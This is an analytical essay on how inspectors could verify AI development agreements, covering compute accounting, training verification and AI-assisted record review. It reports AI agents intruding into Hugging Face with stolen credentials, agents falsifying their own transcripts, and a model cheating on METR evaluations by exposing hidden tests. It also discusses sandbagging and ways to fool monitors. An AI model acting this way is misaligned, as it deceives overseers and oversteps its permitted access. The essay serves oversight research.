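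Inspectors might also want to know whether a model belongs to a series. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that older weight tests recognise two models trained from the same base, but often can't tell different sizes in one series from unrelated models. Their own method takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights for each group of weights in each layer, then compares how these values rise and fall from the first layer to the last. In a study of more than 110 pairs, it separated models in the same series from unrelated models more clearly. If a laboratory described a model as a one-off and the test suggested that it belonged to a series, inspectors could ask to see the other models.

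Editing a model can hide its origins from some tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several tests after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. In its results, one measure showed almost no sign that the pruned model was related to the original, while two others remained stable.

The choice of test also depends on the inspectors' access to the model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some tests need the model's weights, some need a record of its internal activity while it runs, and others need only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), the testers give the same prompts to a model and its suspected parent and count how often the answers agree. They compare this rate with the model's rate of agreement with unrelated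 models, which also sometimes give the same answer.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that would give inspectors a set of a model's likely ancestors instead of a verdict on one. The paper measures how often the set contains all the true ancestors, which suits inspectors who would rather ask about an extra model than miss one. But inspectors have to supply the candidates, so a parent model that the laboratory never declared won't be among them.

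### Testing whether a training run happened as claimed

Even if two models are related, the laboratory may have lied about how it turned one into the other. Inspectors could check by repeating the training, but repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check small parts of the training.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for inspecting AI training between rival states. At random times, each chip would save a snapshot of the weights it was working on and store the snapshot's hash where the chip's owner could not alter it. The laboratory would keep a transcript of the run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each hash. They would then retrain the model from one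 checkpoint to the next and see whether they got roughly the same weights.

It is hard to keep a large run out of such a sample. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips secretly uses 600 of them for 90 days, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Nearly all of the 600 will have saved at least one. If inspectors examine 38 chips, the chance that they pick at least one of the 600 is

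1 − 0.94³⁸ ≈ 90 per cent.

If a researcher instead used eight chips for three and a half days, the same 38 inspections would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from that experiment.

Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide and have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat those features, so inspectors would also have to check for tampering. Shavit also had no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

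The laboratory could also forge the transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that require little enough computation to apply to every part of it. They noticed that a model does unusually well for a while on text it has just trained on. If a laboratory claims to have used certain documents between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the model's performance on them should jump at the seventh. Inspectors need only a sample of the documents to check this.

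Choi and colleagues also wanted developers to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. Otherwise a dishonest developer could start from weights close to the finished model, or design false data that led to it. The checks could add as little as 1.3 per cent to the original run's computation, but the inspectors had to see both the data and the weights.

Later work found weaknesses in the memory test. A model trained on all the declared documents may also have trained on others, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the test does not reliably detect such additions. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one experiment in which a deliberate manipulation got past the test.

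Su and colleagues returned to checking a training run by repeating parts of it. Even an honest repeat gives slightly different results, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Su's team measured how much honest repeats varied on ten processors and treated any larger difference as cheating. The company doing the training must commit to its records before it learns which parts the checkers will repeat. No attack the team tried succeeded, and the system added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

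The method is designed for customers who pay a contractor to adapt an existing model. A contractor that cheats loses its deposit, a penalty that would hardly deter a government. The method also does not keep the training data private during a dispute.

Liu and Sharma keep a signed ledger of the whole run, with a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, and repeat about 1 per cent of the steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a repeat and the laboratory cheats on *k* steps, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

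1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If inspectors repeat a random 1 per cent of the training steps, their chance of catching at least one false step is about 10 per cent if there are 10 false steps, 63 per cent if there are 100 and 95 per cent if there are 300. Fingerprints of the weights make it harder for the laboratory to swap them between steps, a change that repeating steps would not reveal.

Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took up to 19 per cent longer. A 400-billion-weight model is 200 times as large as the largest they tested. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that signs the ledger on the laboratory's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the laboratory can't break this program, which is generous if an intelligence service is helping the laboratory.

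All of these methods require someone to handle the laboratory's data to repeat the training. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by letting the laboratory prove the result of a calculation without revealing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can cover a model's answer, every step of its training, or one property of the training.

Proving every training step is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 15 minutes to prove one step for an older image-recognition model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

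Liang and colleagues describe a narrower method, in which a laboratory proves how well a model did on test questions chosen by the inspectors. The laboratory commits to the model's weights before it sees the questions, so it can't substitute a weaker model afterwards. For a 13-billion-weight model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to check, although these times are for separate components and not a complete audit. Even a complete audit wouldn't show how the laboratory trained the model or whether it had a better one elsewhere.

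### Reconciling the list with chips, staff and products

To find out what is missing from the list, inspectors need a total to compare it with, such as the number of hours the laboratory's chips were available. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe this as compute accounting. The laboratory keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify it, and the laboratory then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would issue a receipt for each job. The receipts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity, after allowing for idle chips.

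Over 90 days, a laboratory with 10,000 chips has

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours.

Suppose that its declared jobs explain 20.3 million of these. The remaining 1.3 million, or 6 per cent, might be repairs, crashes and idle time, or they might be a secret project. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, they represent

1.3 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

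For comparison, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 2.79 million chip-hours for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The unexplained time would cover about 4 per cent of Meta's run and almost half of DeepSeek's, if DeepSeek's figure is right, which some people doubt.

Inspectors would therefore ask for repair records and other evidence that the chips were idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests power meters as one independent check. Inspectors would also have to examine the declared jobs, because a laboratory could hide work inside them. If it exaggerated the length of every job by about 5 per cent, it would gain roughly another million chip-hours without leaving a gap in the register. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how fast each job should have run, which Baker and colleagues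 list as an open research problem. The calculation also leaves out any chips at undeclared sites.

Chip accounting is much less useful against small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the computation in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Scher puts that amount at around 10²¹ FLOP.

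An experiment that uses 10²¹ FLOP would take about 700 chip-hours on the example laboratory's chips, or less than four days on eight chips. More than 1,800 experiments of that size would fit into the unexplained 1.3 million chip-hours. The original experiments on the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, would take only about 28 chip-hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation because they were more efficient ways to do the same arithmetic, which researchers could test without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed many chips at once, but only briefly.

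These figures probably make secret research look easier than it would be. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work testing whether ideas held up in larger models. Scher reports that many don't. A laboratory that wanted to rely on a secret method would probably have to try it on a larger model first, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

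Barnett also found that the computation behind new innovations, excluding the negligible cases, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, or about 700,000 chip-hours here, more than half of the unexplained time. But the trend comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments and look for methods that need less computation.

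Staff records could help inspectors find work that uses few chips. Inspectors could compare the payroll with the names in the code history, the scheduler log and the project list. If 40 researchers were on the payroll all year but only 25 appear in the other three, some of the missing 15 may be managers or on leave, but a few may be working on something undeclared. Scher thinks there are perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide who could advance the most powerful AI. He also suggests having several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way.

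This check will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, because they don't appear on the payroll. Counting chips could miss some of them too, since a small model may run on an ordinary computer that nobody counts.

Inspectors could also check that every model the laboratory sells matches an entry in the inventory. They could put the same questions to the public service and to the listed weights, then compare the answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest running models on protected hardware that can confirm the weights and code in use are the ones inspectors evaluated. If a product is clearly better than any model on the list, the list is probably incomplete. But a laboratory can keep its best model for its own researchers, and these checks would miss it.

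### What inspectors could use now

Inspectors could start hashing files, keeping ledgers and comparing logs with payrolls almost as soon as a laboratory let them in. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could also count chips in person without new technology. Inspectors could use the ancestry tests on models that nobody has tried very hard to disguise. A cryptographic escrow would need no new mathematics, but the parties would have to agree on what belongs in the declaration.

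Repeating parts of training runs is further from being practical. Neither side would want to send its data to the other's computers, so they would need a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In 2024, they thought most of the methods they had surveyed needed years of development. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected that states could get round the hardware-based checks unless researchers did substantial further work. One open problem was how to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial repeat.

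The 2026 experiments have made repeats need less computation and allow better for rounding differences. But they were tested only by researchers trying to cheat their own systems, not against a government that controlled the building, the chips and the staff. Full proofs of large training runs remain impractical.

A laboratory could start a ledger long before negotiators agree on how to repeat a training run. If it waits for that agreement, its earlier records may have only the dates assigned by its own computers.

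## Reading a laboratory's records at scale

An inventory would list a laboratory's records, but inspectors would still have to read them to find out what research it had done. At Strasbourg, Goudsmit and a colleague read the physicists' letters themselves. An AI laboratory's messages, code changes and experiment logs could easily number in the millions. Its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, add many more. A small team would have to choose carefully what to read and leave most of the reading to software.

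### Inspectors inside the company

Whole-lab inspection would put inspectors inside the lab and give them very wide access to these records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, proposed it in reply to sceptics who had argued that a slowdown agreed between the United States and China would have to wait for monitoring technology that neither state could defeat.

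Each country would admit the other's inspectors to its leading AI companies, where they could examine the hardware and question staff. They could also search and read company messages, work logs, code, and data on what the chips were doing, but they could not alter files or stop a training run. The commentary compares this access with what a company's head of information security can see.

Much of this would need no new equipment, because laboratories already keep logs and monitor their own networks. AI Frontiers claims that most AI companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trusted, to search the records for possible violations, and examine the results themselves.

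Suppose an inspector sorts last week's jobs by the number of chips they used and finds that the fourth largest has no project name. The code history gives her the engineer's name, and his messages from that week mention a new way to generate practice problems. She can go to his desk and ask what the job was for. If he lies, his story has to match the log, the code, the messages and whatever his colleagues tell her separately.

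The commentary suggests that detecting banned training runs or research this way may be "largely trivial". That is plausible for a large run, which many people would know about, but it seems optimistic for small experiments, which would be near the bottom of the inspector's list, among thousands of other jobs. The commentary also argues that if inspectors could count nuclear warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Shenzhen and Silicon Valley. But checking a work log requires an inspector to understand what the engineer was trying to do, while she can count warheads without knowing how they work.

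*Article IX* of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would place auditors only in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies. Reports to the treaty's executive council would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. AI Frontiers is less concerned about secrecy, arguing that states can easily steal AI companies' secrets anyway.

### Records on request and resident inspectors

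A government that refused to admit permanent inspectors might still agree to have its laboratories keep records and hand them over on request. Scher expects this to be easier to introduce than resident auditors but to provide weaker evidence. In his informal ranking of twelve methods for monitoring declared organisations, AI-assisted code review comes first, resident auditors second and records on request tenth.

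Inspectors who depend on requests have to know what to ask for, and the laboratory decides which records match the request. If they ask for everything on project 412, they will get whatever the staff have filed under that number, and may never learn that two of the project's engineers spent the spring on something else. An inspector who could search the whole archive would need only the engineers' names to find this out. Requests also give the laboratory time to prepare. A ledger of hashes would make it hard to alter old records in that time, but the staff could still hand over the least informative ones.

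The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 to watch daily operations, as Scher notes. Someone who is there every day learns what a normal week looks like. At an AI laboratory, a resident might notice changes that a document request would probably not reveal, such as a team moving to another floor or no longer posting in a channel it had used constantly.

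But a reactor does much the same thing every month, while a laboratory's normal work keeps changing. The commission's inspectors also work for the plant's own government. Laboratory staff would have good reason to be guarded with a resident from a rival state, and the company's security officers would probably follow her around.

### Choosing what to read

Suppose inspectors have 2.1 million records from a laboratory after removing exact duplicates. Reading them all at a minute each would take 35,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for 17 people. Lawyers have a routine for searching large archives, because courts can order a company to hand over all its documents on a subject.

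The inspectors would begin by searching the records for terms such as the names of banned methods and of people known to work on them. This is quick, and anyone can see why a search returned a record. But a search finds only the words that people used, so a search for "distillation" would miss a team that called its work "the tutor project".

To find such records, reviewers can train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort items into categories. They read several thousand records, including some chosen at random, and mark each as relevant or irrelevant. The classifier uses these decisions to score the remaining records. The reviewers read the highest-scoring ones first, and the classifier learns from their new decisions too, so its ranking should improve. They stop when new batches contain hardly anything relevant.

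Reviewers have to check each other's decisions as they work. For example, two reviewers might mark the same few hundred records as relevant or not without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the definition of relevance is probably unclear, and a classifier trained on their decisions will reproduce the inconsistency.

Say the inspectors read 100,000 records this way, which would take ten people about a month, and find 9,000 relevant ones. They set aside the other 2 million unread. To test whether they stopped too early, they draw 1,500 of the discarded records at random and read them carefully. Suppose none is relevant. If *p* is the share of discarded records that are relevant, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰. It falls to 5 per cent when

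(1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 0.2 per cent.

At 95 per cent confidence, up to about 0.2 per cent of the discarded records, or 4,000, may still be relevant, because a larger share would probably have shown up in the sample.

How reassuring that is depends on how many relevant records the inspectors have already found. If they have 9,000 and are missing at most 4,000, they have at least 69 per cent of the total. If they had found only 500, they could be sure of having only 11 per cent from the same sample. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every relevant record they read. If they overlook one in four, the upper limit on missing records rises to about 5,300.

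A random sample works well for detecting widespread violations, because they leave many records. The table gives the chance that a random sample of 1,500 from 2 million records would include at least one relevant record.

| Relevant records among the 2 million | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | Almost 100% |
| 4,000 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 78% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.075% |

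A banned training run that kept 20 people busy for three months would probably leave thousands of messages, log entries and code changes. A small random sample would almost certainly miss a single file. Inspectors would have to read 1.9 million of the 2 million records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Missing one file could still matter, because a page describing a new training method might be enough for another team to use it.

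Inspectors would do better to search some places more thoroughly than others. If 30 senior researchers were the most likely to have written the decisive file, and 40,000 of the discarded records were theirs, four inspectors could read all of those in about a month. They could also follow references, as Goudsmit did with the addresses in the Strasbourg letters. If a message mentions an attached note, inspectors can go straight to the note, which a random sample would very probably miss.

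### Six days with OpenAI's records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a small outside team had to read a very large set of an AI developer's records in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine records left by AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits.

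OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, it began on 26 June, but nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the team's Redwood member, lists questions that the agreement excluded, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and how well OpenAI had investigated it.

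The team had two main collections. One came from a message board the agents had improvised, and its 1.2 million entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The other consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of working time to finish them.

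The team therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed the agents to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read 1.3 billion tokens in under four minutes. METR took no payment from OpenAI but estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested data and OpenAI's staff extracted it. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The reviewers then substantially revised their report. For example,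 they had thought a recurring term on the board referred to a phase of a project, but then learned that it was an agent's name.

The team had to request the records it reviewed, and their owner was unusually helpful. Even then, the first selection was too narrow. An uncooperative laboratory could have refused the second request, and the team would have published a less accurate account.

METR's best check on the selection was to draw 100 random messages from the board and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts were missing small parts, it estimated its coverage of that activity at a little over 90 per cent.

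Inspectors could check a laboratory's research records by picking 100 jobs at random from the scheduler's log and asking for the notes on each. If the laboratory produced notes for all 100, up to about 3 per cent of its jobs might still have none.

METR also had to consider whether the agents had falsified their own records. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better forgeries. METR also thought it possible but unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. A laboratory with a good reputation could therefore give inspectors false records without knowing it.

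OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the team paraphrased others. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that concern about whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some drafting decisions. It stood by its conclusions, but inspectors with a treaty right to return would face less of this pressure.

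### How far to trust an AI reviewer

METR's Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which three people found hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Some errors were subtler. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the Sol agent that summarised this did not make the deception clear. When the team had another Sol agent review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have *overstated* the problem, so a second opinion from the same model was of little use. METR thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its AI reviewers' mistakes, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without those reviewers.

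Another reason to be careful with Sol was that it had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no specific case of lying, but could not rule out that Sol had misrepresented what other agents did.

Inspectors from a rival state would have even more trouble agreeing with the laboratory on an AI model to review its records. If the laboratory supplied the model, it could train it to ignore certain projects. If the inspectors brought their own, the laboratory would have to let a rival's software read its secrets. The two sides could choose a publicly available model, record its hash and run it on an isolated computer in the building. But the laboratory could then test wordings on its own copy until it found ones that made the model overlook a record.

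Scher adds that inspectors would need to know that a code reviewer had examined the right code every time. Even a perfect reviewer would not help if the laboratory gave it an outdated version.

Inspectors could test an AI reviewer by adding invented violations to their working copy of the records. If they planted 200 and it found 180, it would probably catch between 85 and 93 per cent of similar violations. Real violations might be harder to spot, because the inspectors would have planted only the kinds they had thought of. They could make the test harder by asking a separate team to write records meant to fool the reviewer, and they could repeat the test whenever anyone updated the model.

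Even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when relevant records are rare. Suppose 400 of 2 million records are relevant, and the reviewer finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 360 relevant records and about 20,000 irrelevant ones, so about one flag in 57 will be right. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, six inspectors would need more than three months to check them all.

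The inspectors could set a stricter threshold for flagging records, but the reviewer would then miss more. Checking the flags would remove false alarms but would not recover any of the 40 relevant records the reviewer missed. Losing those 40 would hardly matter if all 400 relevant records concerned one large project, because the inspectors would find it from the other 360. But if one of the 40 was the only record of a banned method, they would miss the method.

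A false finding could also do a lot of damage if it reached the other government before anyone had checked it. That government might accuse the laboratory of cheating, or use the finding as an excuse to leave the agreement. An AI reviewer's flag should therefore serve only as a reason for someone to open the file and ask questions.

### What companies have agreed to show outsiders

Some AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators for longer periods. In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for such access because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before outsiders usually test a model. The promises were voluntary, and the companies kept considerable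 control over what outsiders could see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people could not audit a leading AI laboratory and would spend most of their time just keeping up. He offered no measurements, but METR's experience with the transcripts suggests he was right about people who read the records without AI.

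OpenAI's programme followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

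Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors in OpenAI's safety programme cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. He thought it might still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

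An inspector looking for an undeclared project needs to know what people talk about when they aren't writing for outsiders, so the missing messages would matter a great deal, though they may not matter much to someone testing whether a model misbehaves. OpenAI's assessors are not looking for hidden projects, so their work will provide little evidence on how well whole-lab inspection would find one.

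Evaluators' financial ties can also affect their judgement. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Inspectors paid by a rival government would have no commercial reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate their findings for political reasons.

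Anyone who reads an audit needs to know how thorough it was. In financial auditing, a full audit gives "reasonable" assurance and a lighter review gives only "limited" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. It also calls for deep and timely access, and for auditing that continues as risks change. A report from inspectors who spent six days with selected transcripts should not carry the same level of assurance as one from inspectors who searched a whole archive for a year, even if both report that they found no violation.

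Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Treaty inspectors would need at least the right to tell their own government which records they had requested but not received.

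## Judging what the models and the research amount to

After inspectors read a laboratory's records, they have to judge what the records amount to. The UN teams in Iraq learned from Al Hakam to keep this judgment separate from collecting facts. Judging is hardest when something is close to a legal limit or has both a permitted and a banned use, and weapons inspectors have faced both problems.

### A missile close to the limit

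Inspectors could easily tell that the Scud-B, which flies about 300 kilometres, and the Al Hussein, which flies about 600, broke the 150-kilometre limit on Iraq's missiles. The Al Samoud-2, which Iraq developed between 1999 and 2002 while the inspectors were away, was much harder to classify. In its declaration of December 2002, Iraq gave the missile's range as 150 kilometres but admitted that it had flown further in 13 of 23 tests, by up to 33 kilometres.

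A missile's range depends on its warhead weight, amount of fuel and engine burn time, all of which engineers can change after a test. So while a flight of 183 kilometres proves that the missile can fly that far with that load, a flight of 140 kilometres would not have shown that 140 was its limit.

Hans Blix, who then headed UNMOVIC, asked missile experts from seven countries to examine the data. They met in New York on 11 and 12 February 2003, as Aita reported in *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*. According to an UNMOVIC letter that the American columnist Galen reproduced, the panel used the inspectors' knowledge of Iraq's programme, information Iraq had presented in the previous weeks, and four separate computer simulations. It judged that the Al Samoud-2 could exceed the limit. UNMOVIC then declared the missile prohibited and began to supervise its destruction.

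The inspectors also had a simpler rule. In 1994, UNSCOM told Iraq that the body of its liquid-fuelled missile must not be more than 600 millimetres wide. An earlier version measured 500 millimetres, while the Al Samoud-2 measured 760. For a missile of a given length, the amount of fuel grows with the square of the diameter, as the Washington Institute explained, so the wider missile could carry

(760 ÷ 500)² ≈ 2.3 times

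as much. The Institute for Science and International Security gave another reason for the rule. Inspectors had judged that Iraq could not mount a nuclear warhead on a missile narrower than 600 millimetres, and the warhead it was designing before the Gulf War needed about 800.

An inspector can check a diameter with a tape measure, without arguing about fuel or warheads. UNSCOM added similar rules against reusing parts of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, in missiles aimed at the ground. Iraq never formally accepted these rules, but it produced no missiles that broke them while inspectors were in the country. The inspectors left in December 1998. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the head of Iraq's military industries approved the 760-millimetre design in June 2001.

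Diameter is only a proxy for range, so the rule could be wrong in either direction. A wide missile with a very heavy warhead might fly less than 150 kilometres. The rule also covered only liquid-fuelled missiles, and Iraq was developing a solid-fuelled one, the Al Fatah, whose range the experts had to estimate by simulation.

### Laboratories with two uses

The same equipment in a biological laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors there have no measurable threshold like the 150-kilometre limit, so they have to judge what the staff intend to do with the equipment.

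In January 1991, the Soviet Union admitted an American and British team to four institutes known to Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who had defected to Britain and described a secret biological weapons programme. At his old institute in Leningrad, the team found chambers for testing sprays and explosions. Their hosts said the chambers were for agricultural projects and that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

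In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open more of their non-military sites to each other. American and British officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russian officials visited three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994, according to a government answer published by the UK Parliament.

The visitors to Russia saw large production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers, and rooms that could hold equipment for filling weapons. Some sites had stronger containment than their current work needed, which suggested a weapons purpose. At Al Hakam, by contrast, weak containment had led inspectors to clear a real weapons factory. No single piece of evidence from the Russian visits was decisive, so the visitors relied heavily on defectors to interpret what they saw. One defector, a former deputy director of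 the Soviet programme, had helped host the 1991 visits and confirmed that the Soviet side had used deception.

The Russians also drew conclusions from equipment. On a visit to the United States in December 1991, they saw old storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict filling lines from a weapons programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. They claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve, but the equipment's age and condition made the claim weak.

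In November 1992, a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute and concluded that its current work was innocent. The American and British observers, who had asked the questions while the Russian commissioners watched, thought the inquiry was superficial. Ten years later, Western specialists were still divided over whether the Russian programme was operating, dormant or beyond revival, partly because they had filled the gaps left by the visits with other intelligence and political assumptions.

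David Franz, an American army scientist who took part, thought the teams should have included more scientists. In an interview with the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), he recalled negotiations in Moscow around October 1994, when the lead American negotiator sent him and a Russian colonel to another room to settle disputed text because it was "only science". They finished in twenty minutes, while the diplomats went on arguing.

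The two colonels had similar training and easily agreed on the wording of a technical rule. They might have found it harder to agree on whether a particular laboratory had broken it, because that depended on facts that one government was hiding and that a Russian officer had good reason not to admit.

### What a test score can prove

Inspectors can test a model by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. The result depends on how the instructions are worded, which tools the model may use and how much computation it may use for each answer.

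A test score is a lower bound on what people could get a model to do, just as a flight test gives a lower bound on a missile's range. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 programming tasks. It completes 55 when inspectors let it run its own code and correct the errors, and 65 after they then train it briefly on similar problems. Someone with the weights could therefore get a score of at least 65, and a more skilful team might get 80.

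If an agreement capped model ability, a high test score could prove that a model exceeded the cap, but a low score could not prove that it complied. Scher thinks it is not currently feasible to establish an upper bound on a model's ability. A laboratory might also train a model to do badly on the inspectors' tasks. Inspectors with access to the weights could try to restore the ability with further training, but they would need chips, time and staff about as skilled as the laboratory's own. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

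Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it later used to read the Hugging Face transcripts. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For this, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

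Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs that exposed the hidden tests METR used to mark its work. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
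| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can give different time horizons depending on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails the other 6. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the testers exclude the 8 attempts, the model has solved 6 out of 12 and its horizon is about 16 hours, but the estimate is less certain because it rests on only 12 results. METR lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks by excluding attempts that involved cheating.

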